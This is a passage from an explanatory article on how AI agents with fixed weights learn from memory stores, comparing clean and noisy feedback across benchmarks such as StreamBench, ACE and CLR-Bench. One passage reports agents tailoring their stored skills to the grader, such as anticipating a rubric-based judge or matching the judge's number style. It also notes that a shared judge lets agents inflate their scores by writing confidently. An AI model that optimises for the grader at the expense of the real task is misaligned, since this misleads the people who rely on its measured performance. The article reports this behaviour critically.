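# Clean and Noisy Feedback in AI Agents That Learn from Experience

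## How an agent learns from feedback while its model stays fixed

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks over several steps, usually with tools such as a search engine, a database or a code interpreter. Its abilities are stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and these rarely change after release. Retraining is possible but expensive. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) write in *Learning on the Job* that it requires training infrastructure, risks making the model forget things it could do before, and means repeating evaluation and safety checks after every update. So by default, an agent that works out a difficult request today has to work it out again if it gets the same request tomorrow.

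An agent can learn with less compute if its weights stay fixed and it instead keeps a memory store, which is text that it saves between tasks and rereads later. MemPrompt, a system from 2022, did this with GPT-3 by saving users' feedback and looking it up for later requests. Commercial developers have also taken up the idea. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude keeps memories of its work, and how a process called "dreaming" organises those memories and corrects mistakes in them.

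Stored text helps only if it is right, which depends largely on how the agent found out whether its attempt had worked. Many benchmarks use a known answer to judge the attempt. A deployed agent usually has no such answer. *Echo* (2026) describes this as the absence of an "automatic oracle", meaning that when the agent changes a file or a record, nothing in the environment computes whether the change was what the task required. Feedback is clean when the judgment is always correct and arrives every time, and noisy when it is sometimes wrong, late or missing.

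### The learning loop

Tablan and colleagues ran their experiments in a simulated bank. When a customer asks, for example, which credit card suits a frequent traveller, the agent searches its memory store for notes on similar requests and reads them alongside the conversation. It then looks up policy documents, asks questions, and perhaps changes a record in the bank's database. After the conversation ends, the agent receives a verdict and writes a note to the store that takes the verdict into account. It serves the next customer with the same weights and a slightly different store. In this system, any note the agent tries to save during a conversation has no effect, which keeps confident mistakes out of the store until there is some evidence about them.

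Wu, Tam and colleagues (2024), in *StreamBench*, a benchmark for agents that improve over a sequence of tasks, give the loop a compact notation. The agent's output is

ŷ = f(p(x, r(M)) | θ)

Here x is the task, M is the memory store, and r is the retriever, which selects entries from M. The template p combines those entries with the task into a prompt. The language model f, with weights θ, turns the prompt into the output ŷ. The environment then returns feedback

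fb = g(x, ŷ)

where g stands for whatever supplies the verdict: a user, a program that runs the agent's code, the response of an online service. In StreamBench fb is 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one. An update follows, and in principle it could alter p, r, M or θ. With θ fixed, the simplest update adds the pair (x, ŷ) to M when fb = 1 and leaves M alone when fb = 0.

Wu and colleagues score the agent with a function h(ŷ, y), which compares the output ŷ with the correct answer y and is separate from the feedback function g. The two functions agree in a clean experiment, but in deployment there may be only g, and its feedback can become very different from what h would have returned before anyone notices.

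Real systems do more between writing and reading entries than this rule describes. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the formation of new entries, the "evolution" of the store, and retrieval. During evolution, the system merges duplicates, resolves conflicts and removes entries of little use. A wrong verdict can do damage at any of these stages, for example by leading the system to admit a bad entry or to resolve a conflict between two entries in favour of the wrong one.

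*A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes "intra-test-time" evolution, in which an agent criticizes its own work and retries the same task, from "inter-test-time" evolution, in which it carries lessons to later tasks.

### What agents store

In the most literal form of memory, an agent keeps the whole attempt, with its task, actions and results. Hu and colleagues call this case-based memory. A later reader can in principle check what happened, but attempts are long and take up a lot of space in the prompt. In *S3Gym* (2026), a study of agents that test and grade themselves, the agent keeps whole attempts along with its own scores. *S3Gym* also tests an alternative in which the model condenses the scored attempts into a summary of strategies to retain, mistakes to avoid and directions for the next round.

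That summary is already close to a store of short lessons. ExpeL, an early system that *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) describes, keeps both successful attempts, as examples, and general insights in plain language. Tablan and colleagues use a stricter format. Their agent writes one rule per conversation, in the pattern "WHEN this situation arises, THEN do this", and a program checks that the values determining the decision appear word for word. If the agent knows only that it failed, it may record what to avoid but not what would have been right.

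Agents also store procedures. Agent Workflow Memory extracts recurring sequences of steps from successful attempts and, as *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents* (2026) explains, replaces the specific values in them with variables. A skill is a reusable document or program that describes how to do a kind of task. Voyager, an agent that plays a computer game, stores its skills as code. SkillRL has a stronger "teacher" model distil general strategies and task-specific advice from both successes and failures. The resulting library uses 10 to 20 times fewer tokens (the word fragments that models read) than the raw attempts would. Unlike prose, code can be run by the agent, though a program that runs can still do the wrong thing.

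A fourth format is the growing list of instructions. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls this list a playbook. Each bullet in it has an identifier, a short piece of content (a strategy, a fact about the domain or a common failure) and two counters for how often the bullet helped or harmed. The same language model plays three roles. As Generator, it attempts the task and marks which bullets were useful or misleading; as Reflector, it draws lessons from the attempt; and as Curator, it turns those lessons into small additions, which ordinary code merges into the list. The additions are small because a model that rewrites the entire list at every step can suddenly shrink it and lose most of the detail. Feedback affects the playbook both when the Reflector draws lessons and when the Generator marks existing bullets, so bad feedback can add a wrong bullet and later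 raise its helpful count.

Distilling an attempt into a one-line rule removes the evidence that the attempt was flawed, which is a problem when feedback is noisy. A full record of the attempt keeps at least some of that evidence, such as an odd query result that the agent ignored.

### Where the verdict comes from

The most informative feedback is the correct answer. In the banking experiment, this was the verified sequence of actions, which the agent received once, after a failure. In a workplace, it could be a resolved support ticket, an expert's review or a ruling on policy. Such answers are expensive, and Wu and colleagues note that supplying the exact code or the full specification of a tool call for every task is often impractical. *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) accounts for this expense by limiting which true outcomes a method may read. One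 class of methods never reads them. Another may read them for exactly ten tasks per simulated world, before deployment, as a stand-in for expert labels. A method that reads them for every task serves only as an upper bound on what any feedback could achieve.

Feedback can be as little as one bit that marks an answer right or wrong. When that bit comes from the known answer or an official test, it is called ground-truth feedback, and it is as accurate as the answer or test. The thumbs-up button in a chat product also produces one bit, but it is far less reliable, so a benchmark that supplies perfect bits doesn't simulate the errors in real users' feedback.

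Execution signals are evidence that the task environment provides without an answer key, such as error messages, failed type checks or a program's output. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) uses them to check an agent that turns questions into database queries. Its detector flags a query that crashes, times out, gives different results on identical runs or returns nothing when the question expects an answer. It also flags a query that filters on a name absent from the question, which probably means the agent copied the name from another stored case. About 90% of the flagged entries were wrong. However, the detector misses many wrong queries, because a query can run without problems and still answer a different question.

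Where no such evidence exists, the agent can rely on self-judgement, in which its own model or a similar one judges the attempt without the correct answer. Self-judgement is popular because it takes one more model call and is available for every attempt. For example, ReasoningBank, a well-known system that stores lessons from successes and failures, gets its verdicts from a language-model judge. Users come last in this order because their reactions are irregular. A customer may accept a proposal, a colleague may edit a draft before sending it, or someone may complain two weeks later, but most people do nothing.

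| Source | Accuracy | Coverage | Delay | Information | Errors like the agent's own? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | As good as the answer key | Benchmarks, plus a few tasks that experts label | None in a benchmark; often days at work | The right result, sometimes every step | No |
| Right-or-wrong bit | Exact from an answer key; less so from a person or a partial check | Every benchmark task, some deployed ones | Seconds to days | One bit | No, unless a model sets the bit |
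| Execution signal | Alarms are often right; silence proves little | Tasks that run code, queries or tools | Usually seconds | An error message, a failed test, a strange output | Rarely |
| Self-judgement | Uneven | Every attempt | Seconds | A verdict and an explanation, either of which may be wrong | Often |
| User reaction | Sometimes mistaken | A minority of tasks | Seconds to weeks | Anything from a click to a full correction | Less often |

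The amount of information in feedback matters even when the feedback is always correct. Tablan and colleagues gave the same agent either a pass/fail bit or a correction on 97 banking tasks, with four attempts at each. Without memory, the agent never solved 84 of the tasks. It solved 5 of those 84 at least once with the bit, and 22 with corrections. A failure bit rules out only one approach, so the agent must keep searching, which a correction makes unnecessary. But more detail does not always help. *Evo-Harness* (2026) lets agents revise their own stored skills. On the CL-Bench benchmark, they scored 34.0% with full diagnostic feedback, including error traces and test failures, and 29.9% with minimal feedback from the environment. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of software repairs, minimal feedback did as well or very slightly better (67.3% against 67.0%).

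The last column of the table is the least obvious and probably the most important. A judge's random errors on similar tasks tend to cancel as experience accumulates, but a judge that shares the agent's blind spots approves the same mistake every time. Asadolahi and colleagues measured shared errors on a store of factual answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 had written and graded. They had other judges regrade the answers, then correlated each judge's errors with those in the self-grades. The correlation was 0.31 for GPT-5.4, a stronger model from a different company, and 0.05 for a verifier that looked up outside evidence.

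Studies disagree on whether using a judge from another developer helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer or have the same base architecture, which would favour using a judge from another developer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers are about as correlated as judges from one provider. The 2026 finding is more relevant to a learning agent because it rests mainly on how models judge pairs of responses, while the 2025 finding rests mainly on how they answer multiple-choice questions. Neither paper gives much reason to expect a more accurate judge to be more independent.

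Users seem to notice things that language models miss. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) examined faults that a model could repair only with a user's feedback. In those cases, a strong language-model judge often could not identify the response that had fixed the problem.

### Measuring a judge and its effect

A judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to what it lets into a store. If 60% of attempts are correct, a judge that accepts everything is 60% accurate but filters nothing. Two rates are more useful. Leniency, ℓ, is the share of wrong attempts that the judge accepts. Sensitivity, s, is the share of correct attempts that it accepts. A perfect judge has ℓ = 0 and s = 1.

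Suppose that the store keeps only accepted attempts, and let e be the agent's error rate. Wrong attempts that get in make up eℓ of all attempts, and correct attempts that get in make up (1−e)s. The share of wrong entries in the store is therefore

eℓ / (eℓ + (1−e)s)

Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, of which 60 are correct and 40 are wrong. If the judge accepts 90% of the correct attempts (a sensitivity of 0.9) and 40% of the wrong ones (a leniency of 0.4), the store receives 54 correct entries and 16 wrong ones, so about 23% of its entries are wrong. With a perfect judge, the store would receive only the 60 correct attempts.

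Under this formula, judging multiplies the ratio of wrong to correct attempts by ℓ/s, which here changes it from 40:60 to 16:54. When ℓ equals s, the judge does no better than accepting attempts at random. Hard tasks are dangerous even when the judge gets no worse. If only 20 of the 100 attempts are correct, the same judge admits 32 wrong entries and 18 correct ones, so 64% of the store is wrong.

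Asadolahi and colleagues measured these quantities for their database agent on BIRD, a benchmark of questions about real databases. The error rate was 0.32, leniency 0.76 and sensitivity 0.90, which gives a wrong share of 0.28. This calculation assumes a single pass in which the error rate stays constant. The wrong share in the real store was higher, because stored errors cause new ones. The formula also does not cover stores that keep lessons from failures as well as successes, where a correct attempt that the judge rejects can produce a warning against something that works.

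The agent's performance matters most in the end. Gain is the agent's score after learning minus its score before learning or without memory. Gain retained is the gain under worse feedback divided by the gain under clean feedback. In the banking experiment, the open-weight model Mistral Large succeeded on 6.4% of attempts without memory, 10.3% when it learned from the bit and 17.0% when it learned from corrections. The gains are 3.9 and 10.6 points, so the agent retained about 37% of the gain when it had only the bit. Both signals were perfectly accurate, so the loss came entirely from missing information and not from noise. The figure is rough because each condition ran only once. The researchers also work for The Memory Company, whose memory system they were testing.

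Gain retained is negative when bad feedback leaves the agent performing worse than it did with no memory, and it means little when the clean gain is close to zero. It also depends on which tasks the researchers score. Tablan and colleagues scored repeated attempts at the same 97 tasks, with a simulated customer whose wording varied. A harder test is to freeze the memory store and score the agent on held-out tasks, which it never learned from. An agent could retain much of its gain on familiar requests but very little on held-out tasks.

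## What feedback the benchmarks give

Most measurements of how much agents gain from experience come from benchmarks with clean or nearly clean feedback. StreamBench, which describes itself as the first benchmark of improvement over a stream of varied tasks, already gave such feedback in 2024.

### StreamBench and its correctness bit

Earlier benchmarks measured what a language model could do before learning from experience. To measure improvement, Wu and colleagues shuffled the tasks within each of seven existing datasets and gave them to the agent one at a time. In Spider, CoSQL and BIRD, the agent writes database queries. In DS-1000 it writes Python code, and in ToolBench it calls online services. In DDXPlus it reads a patient's profile and chooses among 49 diagnoses, and in HotpotQA it answers questions by combining information from several documents.

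After each answer, the agent learns only whether it was correct. For a database query, a program runs both the agent's query and a reference query and compares the results. For Python code it runs test cases, and for a diagnosis it checks the answer key. ToolBench is a partial exception, because a language model judges any tool arguments written in natural language. The agent's score is its average over the whole stream, with no separate test afterwards, so early mistakes count against it. Each task appears only once, so the agent cannot raise its score by memorising answers.

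Wu and colleagues compared four methods without memory and four with it. The simplest method without memory gives the model only the task. The others add a few worked examples, ask for step-by-step reasoning, or have the model criticise and revise its own answer. Among the methods with memory, GrowPrompt keeps the most recent attempts in the prompt, while MemPrompt stores every attempt and retrieves the ones most similar to the current task. Both include a written note of whether each past answer was correct. Self-StreamICL stores only correct answers. In the fourth method, three models take turns answering and share one store of correct answers.

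The table gives average scores, in percent, for three small models of the time: GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku.

| Dataset | Tasks | No memory | All attempts stored, with verdicts (MemPrompt) | Only correct attempts stored (Self-StreamICL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 2,147 | 67.89 | 70.78 | 74.63 |
| CoSQL | 1,007 | 50.55 | 53.29 | 55.05 |
| BIRD | 1,534 | 29.60 | 31.99 | 35.31 |
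| DS-1000 | 1,000 | 37.70 | 35.47 | 41.30 |
| ToolBench | 750 | 61.38 | 64.31 | 71.33 |
| DDXPlus | 1,764 | 52.85 | 54.02 | 70.56 |
| HotpotQA | 1,500 | 48.49 | 52.62 | 54.80 |

The difference is largest for medical diagnosis. Storing every attempt with its verdict added 1.2 points, while storing only the correct attempts added 17.7. The shared store scored higher still, at 83.50%. Although storing every attempt raised the average score, it lowered Gemini's score on DDXPlus from 50.57% without memory to 43.59%.

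Wu and colleagues tested whether the wrong answers were the cause by rerunning GrowPrompt and MemPrompt with only wrong past answers in the prompt, and again with only correct ones. The wrong answers lowered scores, sometimes below the no-memory baseline, even though the prompt labelled them as wrong. The correct answers consistently raised scores above that baseline. This fits earlier findings that wrong examples in a prompt can distract a model. A labelled mistake also rules out only one of the 49 diagnoses.

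The best methods therefore depend heavily on the correctness bit. When the bit is wrong, MemPrompt mislabels an attempt it would have stored anyway, while Self-StreamICL either discards a good example or stores a bad one. Self-StreamICL's entries have no labels, so the model later treats the bad example as a correct answer.

If an agent gets 47% of its diagnoses wrong and stores them all, 47% of its stored entries will be wrong. By a rough calculation, filtering them with a judge whose leniency is 0.76 and whose sensitivity is 0.90, the rates that Asadolahi and colleagues measured on database queries, would only lower that to about 43%. A judge of diagnoses might do better or worse, but StreamBench's correctness bit has a leniency of zero, so it would let no wrong diagnoses into the store.

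Stronger models also benefit from being told whether their answers are correct. GPT-4o rose from 70.64% to 92.01% on DDXPlus when it stored its correct answers. Wu and colleagues did not test whether labelled mistakes still hurt GPT-4o, and a newer model may well learn more from them.

StreamBench marks each answer as correct or incorrect. This single bit is easier to provide than a full answer, and it gives seven very different datasets the same kind of feedback. Wu and colleagues compare it to a thumbs-up button, but StreamBench provides a verdict on all 9,702 answers, while few people rate every answer from a chatbot. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback can be more diverse, noisy and dependent on context.

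### Richer feedback in later benchmarks

Later benchmarks have longer tasks, closer links between tasks and more detailed feedback. *LifelongAgentBench* (2025) organises its tasks around predefined skills, such as particular database and command-line operations. *SkillLearnBench* (2026) includes both agents that revise skills from their own execution and agents guided by a teacher. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) is designed to have agents discover things they could not have known from training, such as the odd conventions of an unfamiliar database or the habits of a poker opponent.

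*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) arranges 100 tasks in each of five domains, including law and healthcare, so that early tasks use skills that later ones need. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) gives an agent at least 12 hours on a single task, such as a large software project or a scientific problem. *More Rules, Longer Lists?* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces CLR-Bench, in which agents must infer hidden rules from a few corrections. The paper contrasts it with Evo-Memory, a 2025 benchmark in which agents also receive feedback on their attempts and carry knowledge between tasks, but have no hidden rule to find.

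| Benchmark | What issues the verdict | When the agent sees it | Detail | Final test on held-out tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamBench (Wu and colleagues) | Answer key, query results or test cases; a language model for some tool calls | After every answer | One bit | No, the score covers the stream itself |
| ContinualSkillBench (Guan and colleagues) | Answer key, numeric check, executable tests, or a language model with a rubric | After every task | Test results, or a score with a breakdown by criterion | No, the score covers the stream itself |
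| Continual Learning Bench (Asawa and colleagues) | A different scoring program for each of six tasks | Depends on the task; never in the epidemiology task | Varies; one composite score in sales forecasting | No, but each system also runs without memory |
| CLR-Bench (Qiu and colleagues) | A program with hidden inputs | After each practice attempt, up to three per level | The failing input, with corrections for specific values | Yes, a separate test with values that practice never revealed |
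| *EdgeBench* | Tests that the agent runs itself, plus a hidden judge | Whenever it runs a test or submits its work | Scores, verdicts or diagnostics, depending on the task | No, learning takes place within one task |

In ContinualSkillBench, agents that retained their experience scored higher than agents that started each task from scratch in 13 of 15 combinations of model and domain. To find out why, Guan and colleagues compared three conditions for two models in three domains. Agents that started from scratch averaged 0.469, agents that kept their past context and feedback averaged 0.585, and agents that also maintained a library of skills averaged 0.582. The library therefore added nothing on average, although it helped on tasks with strict output formats. No condition kept the context but removed the feedback, so the experiment cannot show how much of the 0.116 improvement depended on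 feedback.

Detailed feedback also teaches agents about the grader. Claude Opus 4.7 warned in a skill it wrote for medical questions that a language model with a rubric might be marking the answers, and it listed aspects to cover. GPT-5.3-Codex recommended in a skill for financial questions matching the number style the judge expected. Some of this is ordinary good practice, but some would be useless to an agent whose answers go to a customer. Guan and colleagues suspect that part of the improvement on rubric-graded tasks comes from adapting to earlier feedback, without any reusable skill.

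The rubric judge creates another difficulty, because the same kind of verdict serves as both feedback and final score. In the notation of the previous section, g and h are the same function. If the judge scores confident answers too highly, the agent can learn to write confidently, and its measured score will rise. The feedback looks clean within the experiment because the experiment has no more accurate measure to compare it with.

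Asawa and colleagues separate learning from general ability by running each system twice, once with memory and once without. They divide the gain by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

On a scale with a maximum of 1, a system that scores 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it has a normalised gain of 25%. The best system tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its entire history in the prompt, reached 25.4%. Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), the playbook method, reached 8.6% with GPT-5.4, compared with 20.1% for the same model with its plain history. As in ContinualSkillBench, removing the memory also removes past feedback, so the gain measures their combined effect.

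Agents learned least in the benchmark's epidemiology task, where they estimate survival rates from a series of biased studies and never receive a score. This suggests that the lack of feedback limited their learning, but the evidence is weak because the task is also hard for other reasons, and spurious correlations in the data seemed to mislead the agents.

In the sales forecasting task, an agent can draw the wrong lesson from an accurate score. The agent predicts 75 sales figures and receives one composite score for all of them. In one run, it scored 0.945 and concluded that it had overestimated demand for a bed frame in New York. It flattened that forecast, scored 0.936, decided that it had underestimated demand, and predicted growth of about 16% a year. The agent could not tell from the score which of the 75 figures were off, so it had to work that out from a single store's sales for the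 past year. In the database task, agents did learn that their answers were wrong, but they often kept their incorrect early beliefs.

*EdgeBench* comes closer to how professionals work. The agent can run its own tests as often as it likes, and it can submit its work to a hidden judge, which may impose a waiting period between submissions. The benchmark also scores the work at regular intervals without showing those results to the agent, so ByteDance's researchers can observe progress between submissions. Averaged over all 134 tasks, progress follows a smooth curve,

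S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

where S(t) is the best score so far after time t, S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time at which the agent reaches half of it, and β sets how steeply the score rises. A best score so far cannot fall. If an agent adopts a wrong lesson and its work gets worse, this curve merely flattens. EdgeBench is therefore better suited to measuring how quickly agents find improvements than how often they go backwards, and it does not test whether the lessons carry over to another task.

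### Inferring a rule from a few corrections

Qiu and colleagues designed CLR-Bench so that an agent cannot do well just by repeating what worked, as it can in most of these benchmarks. In one task, the agent writes a program that counts flight segments on expense claims. The instructions exclude segments in "review queue B8" and give one example of an airline in that queue, Lufthansa. The agent learns from the instructions that the label stands for a real-world category, but not which one. The category is the founding members of Star Alliance, an association of airlines.

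The agent practises by submitting up to three programs. When a program gives a wrong count on a hidden input, the agent receives that input and a correction. It learns, for example, that Thai Airways belongs in the queue and that ITA Airways does not. The test then includes founding members that never came up in practice, such as United Airlines, mixed with similar airlines that are not founding members. An agent can pass practice by listing Lufthansa and Thai Airways as exceptions, but to pass the test it has to work out that the category is founding members.

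Each series of tasks has four levels, and each level adds a rule while keeping the earlier ones. The benchmark contains 20 series in 10 domains, with 80 hidden rules in total. Before including a rule, Qiu and colleagues checked that OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna could identify the members of the category but could not infer the rule from the label and one example. They also checked that it could apply the rule when given the corrections and an explanation of what such labels mean.

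Each test consists of five inputs. At level k, k of them contain unseen members and similar non-members, while the rest contain only the original examples. An agent that applies each rule only to its example therefore scores 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% at levels 1 to 4, an average of 50%. The table shows the average score and the share of correct answers on the inputs with unseen members, for GPT-6-Luna and the stronger GPT-6-Sol.

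| Method | Luna, average | Luna, unseen members | Sol, average | Sol, unseen members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 47.8% | 0% | 32.5% | 1% |
| Raw practice history in the prompt | 52.3% | 13% | 70.3% | 49% |
| ACE | 52.5% | 8% | 78.3% | 59% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 52.8% | 8% | 78.5% | 60% |
| ACE, with explanation | 67.0% | 46% | 81.3% | 68% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, with explanation | 68.3% | 43% | 84.0% | 70% |

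Dynamic Cheatsheet rewrites a single page of notes after every attempt. The explanation in the last two rows is the same for every task. It says that each label stands for a well-known named group and describes how to use the corrections to identify it, without naming any of the groups.

With GPT-6-Luna, the agents mostly only wrote down the corrections. ACE's programs correctly excluded the member revealed in practice 92.5% of the time, but they excluded the unseen members only 12.2% of the time. Its notes on the Star Alliance task listed the two confirmed airlines and advised going by the exact airline name. The agent passed 95% of its practice levels, so a benchmark that scored only the tasks with feedback would have missed the problem.

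An agent that doesn't generalise from two examples may just be sensibly cautious. Qiu and colleagues tested this by revealing another member from the second practice attempt on, so that an agent with a list of exceptions would fail again. The extra feedback did little once ACE had condensed it into notes. ACE added the new member to its list but still excluded the remaining unseen member only 9.5% of the time. The feedback helped more when GPT-6-Luna had just its raw practice history and could read all of it, raising its rate of excluding that member from 19.5% to 42.0%.

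GPT-6-Sol usually worked out the category unaided, so better models may overcome much of this weakness. Two methods, however, did not help with either model. Training-Free GRPO compares several attempts at the same task and draws lessons only when some succeed and others fail. In CLR-Bench, its attempts at a given task always had the same outcome, so it stored nothing. ReasoningBank, which retrieves general strategies, did worse than no learning because its strategies led the agent to exclude far too many values.

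All the corrections in CLR-Bench are accurate, so it doesn't show whether an agent that learns better would also be harmed more by a mistaken one. Each rule rests on one example, one confirmed member and one rejected value (plus one more member in the variant), so a single mistaken correction could point to a different group. An agent like GPT-6-Luna's, which only adds names to a list, would then make one wrong exclusion, while an agent that infers categories could wrongly exclude a whole group of airlines.

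### Why benchmarks use clean verdicts

Clean verdicts make an experiment repeatable. A program that compares two query results returns the same verdict every time, while a person might not. Wu and colleagues released the exact order of the tasks in StreamBench, and Qiu and colleagues can regenerate every series in CLR-Bench from a stored random seed. Repeatability matters more for agents that learn than for those that don't, because an early verdict changes what a learning agent stores, which changes its later answers and the verdicts on them. One inconsistent verdict can therefore make two otherwise identical runs diverge.

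Clean verdicts are also cheap, because a benchmark has to score the answers anyway and can pass the scores to the agent at almost no extra cost. The main comparison in StreamBench required about 97,000 verdicts across ten runs with memory over the full set of tasks (three methods with three models each, plus the shared store), too many to pay people to provide. Where no simple answer key exists, experts can write grading criteria once, and the benchmark can reuse them for every agent. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which simulates office work, has 16,125 such criteria. In its main setting, an agent must pass each level to unlock the next, so the verdicts also determine which tasks it can learn from.

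The need for verdicts that are reliable and easy to obtain also influences which tasks end up in benchmarks. Jiang (2026), in *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents*, ranks domains by how faithful their feedback can be. Reasoning problems rank high because their answers are checkable, while image generation and physical robots rank low. Database queries, code and mathematics are popular in benchmarks for much the same reason. Asawa and colleagues required expert reviewers to confirm that the signal in each task was not too subtle or noisy to learn from. That is reasonable if the aim is to test whether agents can learn at all, but it excludes some of the situations in which a deployed agent would have the most trouble.

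The strongest argument for clean verdicts is that they let researchers compare memory methods fairly. If two agents receive different mistaken verdicts, one may score higher by luck. When both receive accurate verdicts, researchers can more easily attribute a difference in scores to what the agents stored and how they used it. Continual Learning Bench made this kind of comparison and found that a plain history beat elaborate memory systems.

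Even a fair comparison of methods under clean feedback may not predict their ranking under noisy feedback. Self-StreamICL beats MemPrompt on all seven StreamBench datasets by keeping only the answers judged correct. MemPrompt also keeps rejected answers, so a correct answer that a judge wrongly rejects stays in its store. With enough wrong verdicts, MemPrompt could come out ahead, but a benchmark whose verdicts are always right can't be used to measure how many that would take.

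## How much improvement remains without the correct answers

The most direct way to measure how much a learning agent depends on clean feedback is to run the same method with and without the correct answers. Zhang and colleagues did this for Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), which collects lessons in a playbook of short bullets. Without the answers, the agent kept anywhere from none to all of its gain, depending on the task and the model.

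### ACE with and without labels

ACE has three roles (Generator, Reflector and Curator), and only the Reflector receives the correct answers, which Zhang and colleagues call ground-truth labels. For a financial question, its input consists of the question, the Generator's reasoning and answer, the correct answer, any feedback from the environment, and the bullets the Generator used. It then identifies the mistake, explains its cause, states a principle to remember, and tags each bullet as helpful, harmful or neutral.

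Without labels, the Reflector has to do the same work but isn't told whether there was a mistake. In the published prompt, its task is to diagnose why the reasoning went wrong. If Zhang and colleagues kept that wording when they withheld the labels, the Reflector may have looked for errors in correct answers.

The experiments covered two ways of learning. In offline learning, the agent goes through a set of training tasks up to five times and is then tested on held-out tasks. In online learning, it works through the test tasks once, answering each one before updating the playbook.

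The table below gives the offline results on three benchmarks. In AppWorld, the agent writes code to operate simulated apps, such as email, music and payment apps. In FiNER, it labels items in companies' financial filings with one of 139 categories. In Formula, it applies financial concepts and does calculations. Gains are in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Model | Score before learning | Gain with labels | Gain without labels | Gain retained |
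|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 42.4 | 17.0 | 14.8 | 87% |
| AppWorld | GPT-OSS-120B | 34.6 | 5.9 | 4.8 | 81% |
| AppWorld (easier tasks only) | GPT-5.1 | 54.2 | 6.0 | 7.1 | 118% |
| FiNER | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70.7 | 7.6 | 0.4 | 5% |
| FiNER | GPT-OSS-120B | 66.6 | 7.2 | 3.1 | 43% |
| FiNER | GPT-5.1 | 73.5 | 7.5 | 4.7 | 63% |
| FiNER | Llama-3.3-70B | 62.5 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 71% |
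| Formula | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 67.5 | 18.0 | 15.5 | 86% |
| Formula | GPT-OSS-120B | 71.5 | 17.0 | 12.5 | 74% |
| Formula | GPT-5.1 | 73.0 | 11.5 | 3.5 | 30% |

Without the correct answers, ACE kept 87% of its gain on AppWorld and 5% on FiNER with DeepSeek-V3.1, the model in the paper's main experiments. The 5% is an extreme case. With the other three models, ACE kept between 43% and 71% of its gain on FiNER. Missing labels hurt ACE more than the occasional harmful reflections that Zhang and colleagues injected in a separate test.

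Online, they compared the two conditions only on the financial benchmarks and only with DeepSeek-V3.1. They also ran Dynamic Cheatsheet.

| Method | Benchmark | Change with labels | Change without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | FiNER | +6.0 | −3.4 |
| ACE | Formula | +9.0 | +11.0 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | FiNER | +3.5 | −2.4 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | Formula | +2.0 | −5.0 |

Without labels, learning with ACE lowered the agent's accuracy on FiNER from 70.7% to 67.3%. On Formula, ACE gained two points more without labels than with them, but this difference is too small to show that labels are harmful there. All the Formula scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests a test of about 200 questions, so the difference would come from about four questions.

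Dynamic Cheatsheet gained 2.7 points on average with labels and lost 3.7 without them. It rewrites all its notes after every attempt, which is risky in itself. In one AppWorld run, a single rewrite cut the notes from 18,282 tokens to 122, and accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no notes. But Dynamic Cheatsheet rewrites its notes with or without labels, so rewriting alone cannot explain the gap between the two averages.

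The method also matters. Without labels, Dynamic Cheatsheet lost 3.5 to 8.2 points on the financial tasks with the other three models, while ACE gained with all three. Zhang and colleagues developed ACE and ran both methods themselves, so an independent comparison would be useful.

### What feedback is left

An AppWorld agent gets feedback even without labels, because the environment runs each small piece of code it writes and returns the result. If the agent calls a payment service incorrectly, it gets an error message, looks up the documentation and tries again. When the second call works, the agent has good evidence for a lesson about how to use that service. Zhang and colleagues encourage such lessons by telling the Reflector to record details like whether a service returns whole items or only their identifiers.

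Other mistakes don't show up in execution signals. The Reflector's prompt includes an example in which the agent has to count a user's playlists but reads only a fixed number of pages. The code runs without an error and finds 10 playlists instead of 23, and only a unit test reveals the mistake. The paper does not make clear whether the Reflector still received these test reports when it lost the reference solutions. If it did, the 87% measures how well the agent learns without solutions but with test reports, and the agent would probably keep less of its improvement without either.

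In FiNER, a wrong category is as valid an output as the right one, and choosing it causes no error, so the Reflector can only reconsider the choice using the same knowledge the Generator used to make it. Zhang and colleagues similarly conclude that misleading signals can pollute the playbook when neither labels nor reliable execution results are available.

This explains the contrast between AppWorld and FiNER fairly well, but not the results within finance. DeepSeek-V3.1 kept far more of its gain on Formula than on FiNER, possibly because repeating a calculation is a much stronger check than choosing a category a second time. GPT-5.1 showed the opposite pattern, keeping 63% of its gain on FiNER and 30% on Formula. The model's existing knowledge of each task may matter as much as the feedback the task returns.

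Some of the gain without labels may not come from feedback. An agent that writes down what it knows about accounting and rereads it before each question could improve without finding out whether its answers were right. Jiang argues that to establish that a gain comes from an agent's learning, researchers need to compare the agent with one that has the same budget but does not improve itself. For ACE, one such control would be a playbook that the model writes without attempting any tasks.

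### Agents that judge their own attempts

A method can replace the correct answers with the agent's own verdicts instead of simply withholding them. *HYPERSKILL* (Xu, Yang and Huang, 2026) compared verdicts from the answer key with self-judgement. HyperSkill links each attempt to its steps, the skills it produced and a short lesson. It draws strategies to follow from successful attempts and errors to avoid from failed ones. For a new task, it finds related attempts and retrieves the skills that appear in most of them.

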